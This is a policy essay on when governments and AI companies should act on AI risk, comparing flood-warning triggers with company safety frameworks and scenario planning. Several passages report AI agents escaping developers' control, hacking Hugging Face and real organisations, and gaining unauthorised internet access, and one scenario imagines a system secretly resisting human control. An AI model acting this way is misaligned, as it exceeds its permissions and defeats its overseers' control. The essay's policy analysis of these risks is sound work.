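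A premature law may also address the wrong problem. If legislators had passed the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act within a year, it would not have covered general-purpose models, the systems that worried them most a year later. In the rule's terms, such a law has an r close to zero for the new danger, and it may use up the political will needed for a better one. Bengio and colleagues' phrase about entrenching ineffective measures points to this risk, whereas the 2025 edition mentioned only measures that might prove ineffective or unnecessary. An expiry date would reduce the risk, but it would also give opponents a fixed date on which to end a law that works.

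There is also an argument that q is higher than advocates of early action believe. Google DeepMind assumes that AI capabilities generally don't jump by large amounts, so the risks it considers should not catch people by surprise. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) similarly traces the recent incidents mostly to oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can reduce. But progress can be smooth, as in a 64-fold increase over two years, and still be too fast for a slow measure.

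The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience instead of prediction. They think society has more room to respond to problems as they appear, because research breakthroughs take time to become products that people use. They would rather strengthen institutions and defences against a range of shocks than restrict AI on the basis of one forecast. The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on guessing the right danger. But resilience is often slow to build, so choosing it isn't a reason to start late. It also helps much less against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

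### Measures that don't depend on the date

Some measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments hire technical experts, build the capacity to test AI systems, track capabilities and set up forums where countries can coordinate. These measures are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a completely different technical approach. By contrast, strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if dangerous systems are close, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs is based on the assumption that they are not.

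Ordinary cybersecurity is a good example of a measure that brings benefits early. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that the Swiss cybersecurity agency has confirmed AI-assisted intrusions into organisations that run critical infrastructure. Many of the weaknesses are familiar, but AI lets attackers exploit them more cheaply and persistently. An operator who fixes them benefits now, even if AI progress stops, and benefits more if it accelerates.

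Better measurement has a similar advantage. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists more precise risk assessment among its research priorities because it would reduce the need for large safety margins. An engineer who knows a bridge's strength to within 5 percent can use less steel than one who knows it only to within a factor of two. Companies that want fewer restrictions and people who want more safety both have a reason to pay for more precise assessment. Even The Korea Times, which argues against panic, calls on Congress to fund testing of high-risk models and to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents confidentially.

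People agree on these measures partly because the measures are mild. Even a government with excellent testers has to decide what to do when a model fails a test, and that decision requires a forecast. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of their proposals would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines proved correct. They therefore advise governments to begin at once, prioritize whatever they can do quickly, and plan security measures around the earlier of the plausible dates. They reason that building testing capacity too early costs much less than being caught unprepared. This is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't automatically justify a measure that costs a thousand times as much.

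### How far ahead it is reasonable to look

Some critics object to any planning for future AI. They say it spreads AI companies' hype, distracts from present harms and assumes that technology alone determines what society becomes. Earlier forecasts give the last objection some support. Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recalls predictions that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers and that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions. Neither outcome was as simple or as inevitable as predicted.

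Lazar, a philosopher, nevertheless defends a limited kind of anticipation. He thinks it is especially justified when a technology is advancing rapidly, discoveries could reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. These conditions match parts of the decision rule fairly closely. A wide range of outcomes means that L may be large, people's influence determines r, and rapid progress and quick deployment both lower q. None of the conditions corresponds to C, but Lazar is mainly defending research and design work, for which C is low compared with a ban.

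Lazar disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the condition on speed. He argues that AI models fit into software that billions of people already use, so a company can deploy a new one through an ordinary update. He seems right about access, given how quickly ChatGPT spread, but Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about how long businesses need to reorganise their work. An official worried about misuse should therefore give Lazar's argument more weight than an official worried about employment should.

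Lazar also argues that people should limit their predictions to plausible extensions of today's AI in roughly today's institutions, and ask which features would make particular harms more likely. He calls the limit of what they can reasonably understand this way the "technological horizon". For example, a legislator could ask how agents that reliably manage week-long tasks would change fraud, without forecasting the whole economy of 2035.

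Lazar's best example is discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers showed early on that careless use would produce predictable biases, proposed remedies and argued against deploying systems they could not fix. Lazar credits them with reducing the harm. He may well be right, but he does not compare the outcome with what would have happened if they had kept quiet.

Lazar suspects that even AI that rapidly transforms every part of society lies within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies, and arrive in a world whose broad structure is fairly stable. The last assumption is the weakest. If AI automated most research within a year or two, today's institutions would be a poor guide to what came next, and officials would have much better reason to act on the first dangerous capabilities than on a detailed forecast of the world that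 followed.

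## Can triggers agreed in advance bring action forward?

Waiting for a clear sign of danger works only if somebody acts when it appears. Often nobody does, because officials still have to agree on what the sign means, find the money and decide who is in charge. Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets them settle these questions earlier, under less pressure. The simplest form is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific measure if a specific condition is met.

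The council of a town below a dam might choose in advance an indicator (the level of the reservoir), a threshold (two metres below the top), a measure (moving people out by bus), a responsible body (the fire service) and a source of money (a standing contract with a bus company). When the water reaches the threshold, the fire chief calls the buses. Without the contract, she would first have to ask for a budget.

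A trigger based on a forecast can set off action before a disaster, without a new debate. Aid agencies and flood engineers have built such triggers, and AI companies have made promises that look similar on paper.

### Paying people before a flood

Emergency aid for floods usually arrives long after the water has peaked. In Bangladesh's severe 2019 floods, cash from the United Nations' emergency fund reached households about 100 days after the peak. In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, tried to pay people before the peak. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the attempt.

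The agencies had agreed beforehand on the forecast that would release the money, on what they would do with it, and on its source, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. The forecast was for the Jamuna River at one gauging station, and it worked in two stages:

- Readiness: forecasters had to see more than a 50 percent chance, about ten days ahead, that the river would stay for three days above a flow it reaches roughly once in five years. They saw this on 4 July. WFP then began phoning people on existing lists of poor households to check their details.
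- Activation: the five-day forecast had to put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. It did so on 11 July, which committed WFP to paying.

The first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the gauge. WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to each of 23,434 households. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* puts this at $53 each, so the payments totalled about $1.2 million. More than half the households got theirs on the first day. Others waited while WFP checked their accounts, some until 30 July, after the river had peaked. On average, the money still arrived seven days before the water was highest in the recipient's own village.

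WFP did not choose at random who would be paid. To save time, it had hired only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it could not pay people whose bKash account was dormant, blocked or wrongly recorded. These people were on the same lists as those who got the money, and often lived in the same villages. Ten to twelve weeks later, Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded, and compared the two groups within each village.

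| Outcome | Excluded households | Selected households (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

Most of these effects are modest. The last is large, but it comes from a smaller survey that asked people in December to recall what happened in July. By December, the excluded households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, though adults in the selected households were eating better.

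Nobody surveyed the two groups before the flood, so they may also have differed from the start. Respondents in the selected households had slightly more schooling. Among respondents with no schooling, the effects on children's meals and life satisfaction were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically significant. Some excluded people may have felt worse because they saw their neighbours get money.

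A more important limit is that the study compared payment with no payment, rather than early payment with late payment. The first survey took place around when ordinary aid would have started to arrive, so the results suggest that the trigger spared people up to three months of worse conditions. They can't show that cash five days before a flood does more good than cash five days after it. Households paid a day earlier seemed to do slightly better, but that result disappeared once Pople and colleagues corrected for testing many outcomes.

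A warning may achieve little by itself. Only 60 percent of the excluded households said they had received one, and barely half did anything to prepare. The payment may have helped because people could afford to act, or because they took its arrival as a sign that the flood would be serious. Pople and colleagues could not separate these two effects.

### A date for the next Thames barrier

A five-day forecast is useful for a measure that takes three days to carry out. London's flood defences take decades to plan and build, so a trigger for them has to come much further in advance.

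The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, closes to keep out storm tides. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it helps protect 1.42 million people. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so in 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, adopted a plan with several possible sequences of works, called adaptive pathways. The plan, Thames Estuary 2100, also explains how the agency will choose between the pathways as it learns more.

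The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and how often the barrier closes. Staff check them every five years and revise the whole plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Only the dates for raising the walls change, not the heights they must reach.

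Barrier closures are an example of an indicator that leads to a measure. Each closure takes time away from maintenance and disrupts shipping, so the agency has set a limit of 50 a year on average. By 2021 the barrier had closed nearly 200 times in almost 40 years, or about five times a year. But as the sea rises, more of the ordinary high tides will threaten the walls upstream, and the barrier will have to close for them too. Higher walls would allow the barrier to stay open during those tides. The agency therefore estimates when closures will reach the limit and schedules the work on the walls to finish before then.

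The first full review brought several dates forward. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives 2050, rather than 2065, as the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The agency planned for the highest rate of sea-level rise in the official UK projections.

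The review also changed the estimated lead times. The deadline for the downstream walls remained 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan them instead of five. The latest starting date therefore moves:

Old estimate: 2040 − 5 = 2035
New estimate: 2040 − 15 to 2040 − 10 = 2025 to 2030

Planning has to start five to ten years sooner even though the deadline hasn't changed, and sooner still if construction takes additional time. An agency that monitored only the sea would not have noticed that it needed to start earlier.

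The largest decision is how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, which the Environment Agency expects to stop giving enough protection in 2070. The agency has to choose by 2040, ten years earlier than the original plan required, because design and construction take so long. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options, four of which have similar costs and benefits. Keeping them all open costs money, because the agency needs rights to land for every one, although it will probably use only some of that land.

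The Thames plan is weaker evidence than the Bangladesh payments, because nobody has compared London with a similar city that lacked a plan, and most of the expensive work has yet to be done. A future government could still postpone it, as officials repeatedly postponed the levees around New Orleans. So far, though, the reviews have brought the main deadlines forward without a flood to prompt the change.

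### If-then commitments at AI companies

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, it must have safeguards in place before it develops the model further.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits all three companies with clear internal triggers, named decision-making bodies and firm commitments to hold back models that lack the required safeguards. The companies' frameworks also prompted early action at least twice, when Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025.

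However, those safeguards still allowed both companies to sell their models. A promise to stop is a harder test, because the company loses income and might fall behind its competitors. The company also chooses the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the model has passed, pays for whatever follows, and can rewrite the promise.

### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

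Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change. If two companies are equally advanced and the more careful one stops, the other will probably build the dangerous model at about the same time. The pause then prevents little of the harm but is very expensive for the careful company. It also loses influence over industry standards, and perhaps the income that funds its safety research.

But the exception applies in a close race, when a pledge matters most. A company in that position will be tempted to release a model without waiting for its safeguards. Anthropic also has to judge how far ahead it is, although its rivals don't publish what their unreleased models can do. Almost any company in a close race could honestly conclude that its lead was too small.

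A promise that depends on what rivals do can still be strong, since matching promises could produce a joint pause. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Mengesha welcomes the openness of such a condition but points out that it only relaxes a commitment. No rival has adopted a matching promise.

Nothing outside Anthropic prevented the change. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets developers replace the frameworks they must follow. The change broke no contract with investors or customers, and Anthropic had no money at stake if it broke its word.

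Six months later, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training because its own models had broken into real organisations, even though its policy no longer promised such a pause. The old pledge could still have been useful, since a pledge is meant to prompt action before an incident.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI kept its rule, and in 2026 a model reached the threshold. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

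OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity risk for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities.

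OpenAI broadly did what the framework called for by stopping some of the work, tightening its controls and then continuing. But it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls, and the general release began 27 days after the first announcement. It gave Astra the formal rating four days after restarting its largest planned training run, which it had held back in August. A company that decides when a model has officially reached a threshold can wait until it thinks the safeguards are ready, so the rating may confirm a decision the company has already made instead of forcing one.

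OpenAI also planned to revise its safety rules after the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It may have had good reasons, since the attack had exposed weaknesses that nobody had planned for. Still, a commitment is less useful if the company can revise it in the same season it first applies.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra 18 days after it traced the attack to its own agents, and it cited an escape by a model as a reason for pausing training. The attack itself was also evidence about hacking ability. Government pressure may have contributed too, after the forced delay to GPT-5.6.

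The framework probably had some effect of its own, however. OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent without an incident to prompt it, and would probably have rated Astra without one too. The restricted access also followed from what the model could do, and would have made sense even if no agent had ever escaped. Most likely, the framework led to the rating and the limits on access, while the incidents led OpenAI to tighten its controls on internal work further and sooner than it otherwise would have. Even those controls were incomplete. Less than three weeks after the rating, another OpenAI research model gained unauthorised internet access during training.

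### Should a tripwire act by itself?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI is suited to automatic triggers, and warn against treating capability milestones as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. They point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations, scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They give three reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

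The history that Sarma and colleagues cite is weak evidence against agreed triggers, because no government had promised to act when a model passed a law exam. It shows that officials rarely act on milestones they have made no plans for. The claim has also become weaker since they wrote it in early 2026, because Mythos Preview led to an executive order within about two months, without any agreed threshold.

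The arguments against triggers agreed in advance are stronger than the historical evidence against them. For example, if a government had promised to ban any model that matched the top virology team on the written test, it would have imposed a very expensive measure because of a score that turned out to be a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory.

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment. For example, they suggest that officials rethink any plan based on long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first condition may be close. If METR's horizon was about one working week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks around March 2027, though an official would still have to decide whether succeeding half the time counts as being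 able to complete a project.

Mengesha wants organisations to commit to more than a review, and proposes a public register of their planned responses to possible AI emergencies. An independent panel would write the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan that sets out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

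Mengesha's main argument is that agreed thresholds can help people coordinate. In experiments based on climate change, players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back. An agreed threshold may therefore be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because everyone knows when the others are supposed to act. Sarma and colleagues object that thresholds are hard to get right, but their objection doesn't address this benefit.

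Mengesha thinks openness alone might improve coordination considerably, without legal commitments. Anthropic's reversal suggests that openness has limits, since the company both made and dropped its pledge in public. The proposal's incentives address this better. Organisations could post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. They might also get easier access to public computing or government contracts for filing a good plan. Companies would probably resist the bond, because a precise promise limits what they can do later, and a badly chosen threshold could make them stop unnecessarily.

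A trigger can force a decision without dictating its content, which makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. The Thames plan requires a choice by 2040 but leaves seven options open. In Bangladesh the response was fixed in advance, which was sensible because it was cheap and urgent. How automatic a trigger should be depends mainly on how serious the consequences of a false alarm would be and how much time there is to think. An escaped agent's internet access should be cut automatically, but a national ban on a class of models should be debated for at least a few days first.

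### What the flood schemes have that AI companies lack

| | Bangladesh payments | Thames plan | Anthropic's earlier pledge | OpenAI's Critical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the trigger | River forecasters | Environment Agency | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who bears the cost of acting | UN emergency fund | Public bodies and landowners | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How much practice the hazard gives | Floods in most monsoons | Tides every day | No catastrophe so far | No catastrophe so far |
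| What rivals gain if it acts | Nothing | Nothing | A lead | A lead |
| Result by late 2026 | Paid within three days | Main deadlines brought forward | Withdrawn | Partial pause, then release |

Money set aside in advance made the largest practical difference in Bangladesh. WFP didn't have to appeal to donors on 11 July, so it could pay on 14 July. AI companies, by contrast, lose money when their trigger comes. A bond would change this, and so would a fund that compensated a developer for a required delay, though taxpayers might object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies to wait.

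Whoever decides whether a trigger has been met must also have little to lose by saying so. The forecasters on the Jamuna earned nothing extra if the river stayed low. The Environment Agency is less independent because it both monitors the indicators and helps carry out the work, but it doesn't profit from delay and it publishes its findings. AI companies now let outsiders see more than they once did. METR has worked inside Anthropic, and Illinois will require yearly audits, but each company still writes the framework its auditor will check, including the triggers.

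The June 2026 executive order comes closest to providing an outside judge, because it has the director of the National Security Agency designate the models that pass its cyber threshold. But the order attaches no binding measure to that designation.

Floods happen often enough in Bangladesh for forecasters to learn how accurate their forecasts are. Pople and colleagues stress that the country's river forecasts are unusually accurate, and they warn that the case for paying early gets weaker as forecasts get worse. AI thresholds can't be tested in the same way, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

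The Thames plan offers a partial solution to this. The barrier protects central London against a storm tide with a one-in-a-thousand chance in any year, but the agency gets its practice from high tides and barrier closures, which are frequent and harmless. A developer could likewise count how often its agents try to leave their test environments, which is common enough to track, and agree with an outside body on a monthly limit above which it stops training and makes repairs. The link between these attempts and a catastrophe would still be a matter of judgement, whereas engineers understand how a higher sea causes a flood.

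The flood agencies also have no rival that benefits when they act. This difference from AI companies is the hardest to overcome, and neither more money nor a better test would remove it. A single company's pause trigger will remain fragile unless its competitors accept the same trigger and they can all check each other's compliance.

Defensive spending would be a better place to begin because it avoids most of these problems. For example, Congress could set aside $200 million for emergency software repairs at hospitals and small water utilities, to be released when the National Security Agency finds that a model has passed its cyber threshold. No company would have to slow down, and the agency would not pay for the repairs it triggered. If the alarm were false, the hospitals would still have safer computers, just as poor families in Bangladesh would still have had money for food if the river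 had not flooded. The fund would work for repairs that take weeks, but the money would come too late to replace whole systems.

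## Do scenarios and backcasting change present decisions?

A trigger agreed in advance covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. California's legislators, for example, had not foreseen that a model might escape during a test. Planners use scenarios to prepare for a wider range of futures, and backcasting to work out what they would need to do today to reach a future they want. There is some evidence that scenarios change what experts recommend, but much weaker evidence that they improve decisions. Government decisions on frontier AI are hard to trace to either method.

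### How scenario planning works

American and French government agencies began using scenarios in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last decades. Royal Dutch Shell followed in the late 1960s, and other companies took notice when it coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using the method, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) recount in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Practice varies a lot, but planners usually do something like this:

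1. Choose a user and a decision, such as a health minister who must decide whether to buy AI diagnostic tools.
2. List the uncertainties that matter most to the decision and that nobody can settle yet.
3. Combine possible answers into a few futures that differ sharply but make sense.
4. Put the present plan into each future and look for where it fails.
5. Pick signs that would show which future is approaching, and decide who will watch for them.

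The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) illustrates the middle steps well. In 2023 the office, which advises British ministers, chose five uncertainties about AI in 2030 and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

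Planners can easily skip specifying who will use their scenarios and for which decision, especially when they write for a whole government. OECD's *The Oxford Scenario Planning Approach for Public Policy* (2024), a note on a talk by Rafael Ramirez, states that scenario planning is useful only if planners explicitly define both the user and the purpose.

Even a clearly defined decision may be the wrong one to consider. The Oxford approach addresses this through reframing, in which people immerse themselves in a future that contradicts something they had taken for granted and may then see that they face a different decision. For example, in a scenario where everyone used laptops, the planners at Harford's mainframe company would have had to ask whether to stay in the mainframe business.

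Backcasting starts from the other end. Planners describe a future they want, then ask what must be in place just before it, and what must come before that, until they reach something they can do now. The Government Office for Science tells officials to separate the steps that Britain controls from those it can only influence, and to look for steps that work in several futures. The office hopes that this will free them from a bias towards immediate gains. (The planners of London's flood defences reason in a similar way when they subtract building times from a deadline.)

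### A worked example: reporting AI incidents

Suppose a government outside the United States is deciding in December 2026 whether to make companies report AI incidents. Its first draft copies California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to report only actual harm. Officials compare how the draft and two alternatives would work in three of the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030.

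In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and defences contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the best private ones, and criminals use them widely. In Take-Off, an American partnership of companies and government controls a system that outperforms experts at almost every mental task and secretly resists human control.

| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
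|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | Officials miss little | Officials learn of attacks from the news | Officials see no pattern until it is too late |
| Developers report actual harm | Works, with few reports | Misses most attacks, because developers can't see how people use a downloaded model | Misses early signs that do no harm |
| Developers, cloud companies and large users also report near-misses | Works, but brings in many trivial reports | Catches many attacks | Gives officials some chance of seeing a pattern |

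The draft works properly only in the Slow Burn scenario, where the country needs it least. In Take-Off, incidents "appear isolated or spurious", so officials would have to collect and compare many small reports.

The test also moves officials from asking what developers should have to report to a better question, which is who can notice an incident. In Open Frontier the developer may know nothing about an attack, and in Take-Off the developer is abroad and partly under another government's control. Hospitals, banks and cloud companies are among those that can notice an incident.

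This doesn't settle the matter, because the broader duty is more of a burden. An official who gives Slow Burn a 90 percent chance could reasonably prefer the narrow version, so probabilities still matter even though the scenarios don't include them. She could also start with very short reports of near-misses and watch for signs that the country needs more, such as a shrinking gap between downloadable and private models or a rise in attacks that nobody can link to a developer.

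The officials then imagine that it is December 2028 and the system works. Companies report within three days, and analysts warn other likely victims within a week. Working backwards, they find:

- The reporting office needs six months of real reports to correct its forms and thresholds, so the duty must take effect by June 2028.
- Hiring analysts and building a secure channel takes nine months, so this must start by September 2027.
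- Passing the law takes 12 months. If hiring has to wait for the law, work on the bill should have started in September 2026.

The plan is therefore already three months late. If the office can hire people while the bill is still in parliament, work on the bill can start as late as June 2027. The urgent decision is whether to fund the office before the law passes, which nobody was discussing at the start. An agreement with Washington about reports from American developers would also help, but the government can't guarantee one, so the plan shouldn't depend on it.

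### Four sets of AI scenarios

Real AI scenarios are mostly broader than this. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote a set for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that their Canadian think tank, CIGI, held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials and people from AI companies. The other examples are the British government's scenarios and *AI 2027*.

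| Scenarios | Futures | Likelihoods | What the writers want readers to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Five, with alternative endings | None | Discuss which policies could lead to each future or prevent it |
| Government Office for Science | Five | None | Test policies, plan backwards and prepare for shocks |
| CIGI | Five | None, though a stall "seems unlikely" | Start preparing now, including for superintelligence within five years |
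| *AI 2027* | One story with two endings | The writers' best guess | Debate where AI is heading and how to steer it |

The Brussels set had the most systematic method. The Centre for Future Generations says its team began with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and the team discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, ruling out a Chinese-American arms race without automated AI research removed 128 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten stories, then revised these with the help of 20 experts.

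Counting the outcomes in a set of scenarios chosen this way can mislead readers. The team left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They thought misuse was more relevant to policy, but did not consider such futures unlikely. So the fact that downloadable models cause trouble in most of a set's scenarios would not be evidence that they usually would in reality.

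The yes-or-no questions do make it easier to watch for signs. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7 for Anthropic, still well short of the tripling in the question about AI research. In The Plateau, one of the five scenarios, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. METR's time horizon was still growing fast at that point, so an official could reasonably have started giving that scenario less attention, although a plateau may still come later.

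The British scenarios have the strongest evidence of regular use. The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the 2023 set to test policies. In the one case it describes in detail, the health department adapted three of the scenarios and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about them. The department assumed AI would be highly capable and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. The exercise could therefore show how the health service would cope with powerful AI, but not what would happen if the service planned for powerful AI that never arrived. In its account, the department explains its method but names no policy that changed.

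Cass-Beggs and da Mota make much bolder requests. They want governments to prevent anyone from developing artificial general intelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Officials helped run the workshop, so the ideas reached people who advise a prime minister. But the recommendations are for governments in general, and attending the workshop didn't commit anyone to following them.

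*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than the others, because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues aimed above all to predict accurately. In their story, the leading company must decide whether to slow down, and there is a separate ending for each choice. It also had far more prominent readers. Vice President JD Vance said in a New York Times interview in May 2025 that he had read it, and California's legislative staff cited it in a footnote to their analysis of SB 53.

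The footnote is the clearest link between any of these scenarios and a binding measure, but the link is weak because the same analysis relied on much other evidence. The scenario may not have changed any votes. Vance's interest didn't lead to regulation, and by that December the administration was moving against state AI laws.

The four groups also influenced one another. Özcan and colleagues used computing projections from *AI 2027* and consulted two of its writers, as well as Cass-Beggs and da Mota. At least two people advised both the Brussels and the British teams. A rapid takeoff appears in all four sets partly because some of the same people were involved, so officials shouldn't treat it as four independent warnings.

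Scenarios may have affected decisions in ways that outsiders can't see, because advice to ministers is usually confidential and a new idea may take years to influence a decision. Organisers of scenario exercises could find out more by asking officials, both before and after an exercise, what they intend to do.

### Do scenarios change experts' judgement?

Phadnis and colleagues did this with American transport planners, in workshops for public agencies that wanted advice on what to build over the next 30 years. Experts considered 16 investments at a state transport department and 15 at an ocean port. Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, while keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group. Each group discussed its scenario and judged the investments under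 it. Afterwards, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the results.

At the transport department, experts changed their recommendation, their confidence or both in 189 of 343 cases, or 55 percent. Recommendations to build fell from 274 to 249. At the port, experts did so in 198 of 285 cases, or 69 percent, but the port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence instead of four, so there were more ways to change an answer. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

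The workshops had no control group, since the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some experts probably changed their answers because they had talked to colleagues or been asked twice. But experts were randomly assigned to scenarios, and they became keener on investments that were useful in their own scenario and less keen on those that weren't, so the content of the scenarios probably mattered. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making certain investments, which is sensible when the future is uncertain.

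But scenarios can change judgements without improving them. Some experts studied a single scenario, assigned at random. The assignment was no evidence that this future was likely, yet they moved towards the investments that suited it. A minister who reads only one scenario may do the same. Seeing the full set should help, but it didn't make the experts less confident on average, although advocates often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. The study measured the experts' advice, not what the agencies later built.

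Earlier experiments don't resolve this. Phadnis and colleagues found only three, all with students. After using scenarios, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts, which suggests less confidence, while psychology students became more confident in forecasts for the next five decades. In the third experiment, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes it as surprising that there was so little evidence for a method that takes so many resources.

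### Do companies that practise foresight do better?

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, looked at results instead of opinions. In 2008 they invited 467 European multinationals to complete a questionnaire, and 83 gave usable answers. Managers rated how well their company noticed change, thought through the consequences and tried out responses, and how complex and unstable its market was. Rohrbeck and Kum called a company "vigilant" if its foresight matched what its market required, and "neurotic" if it exceeded that. About 36 percent were vigilant and 16 percent were neurotic.

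By 2015 the vigilant companies' profitability averaged 16 percent, compared with an industry average of 12 percent. Their market value had grown by 75 percent since 2008, compared with 25 percent across the sample. The neurotic companies' market value had fallen by 6 percent. So companies may be able to do too much foresight, though this result rests on very few companies.

Rohrbeck and Kum cannot show that foresight caused the difference, because well-run companies may be good at both foresight and making money. They checked for this by comparing foresight with profits in 2008, and found that the most profitable companies were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. That result counts against the simplest version of the objection, but it suggests another explanation. Companies that have an unusually bad year tend to recover whatever they do, and 2008 was a bad year for many. However,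 recovery alone would not take them above the average.

Rohrbeck and Kum also had a small sample, with profit figures for 70 companies and market values for only 42. They treated any difference above 15 percent as significant instead of calculating how likely it was to arise by chance. Some of the missing companies may have failed or been taken over, which would make the remaining companies look better than the whole group. Foresight in this study also includes technology scouting and work with start-ups, so the results don't show how much scenarios contributed. The study gives a company some reason to try foresight, but it is poor evidence that a government would regulate AI better by writing scenarios.

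### The trouble with a good story

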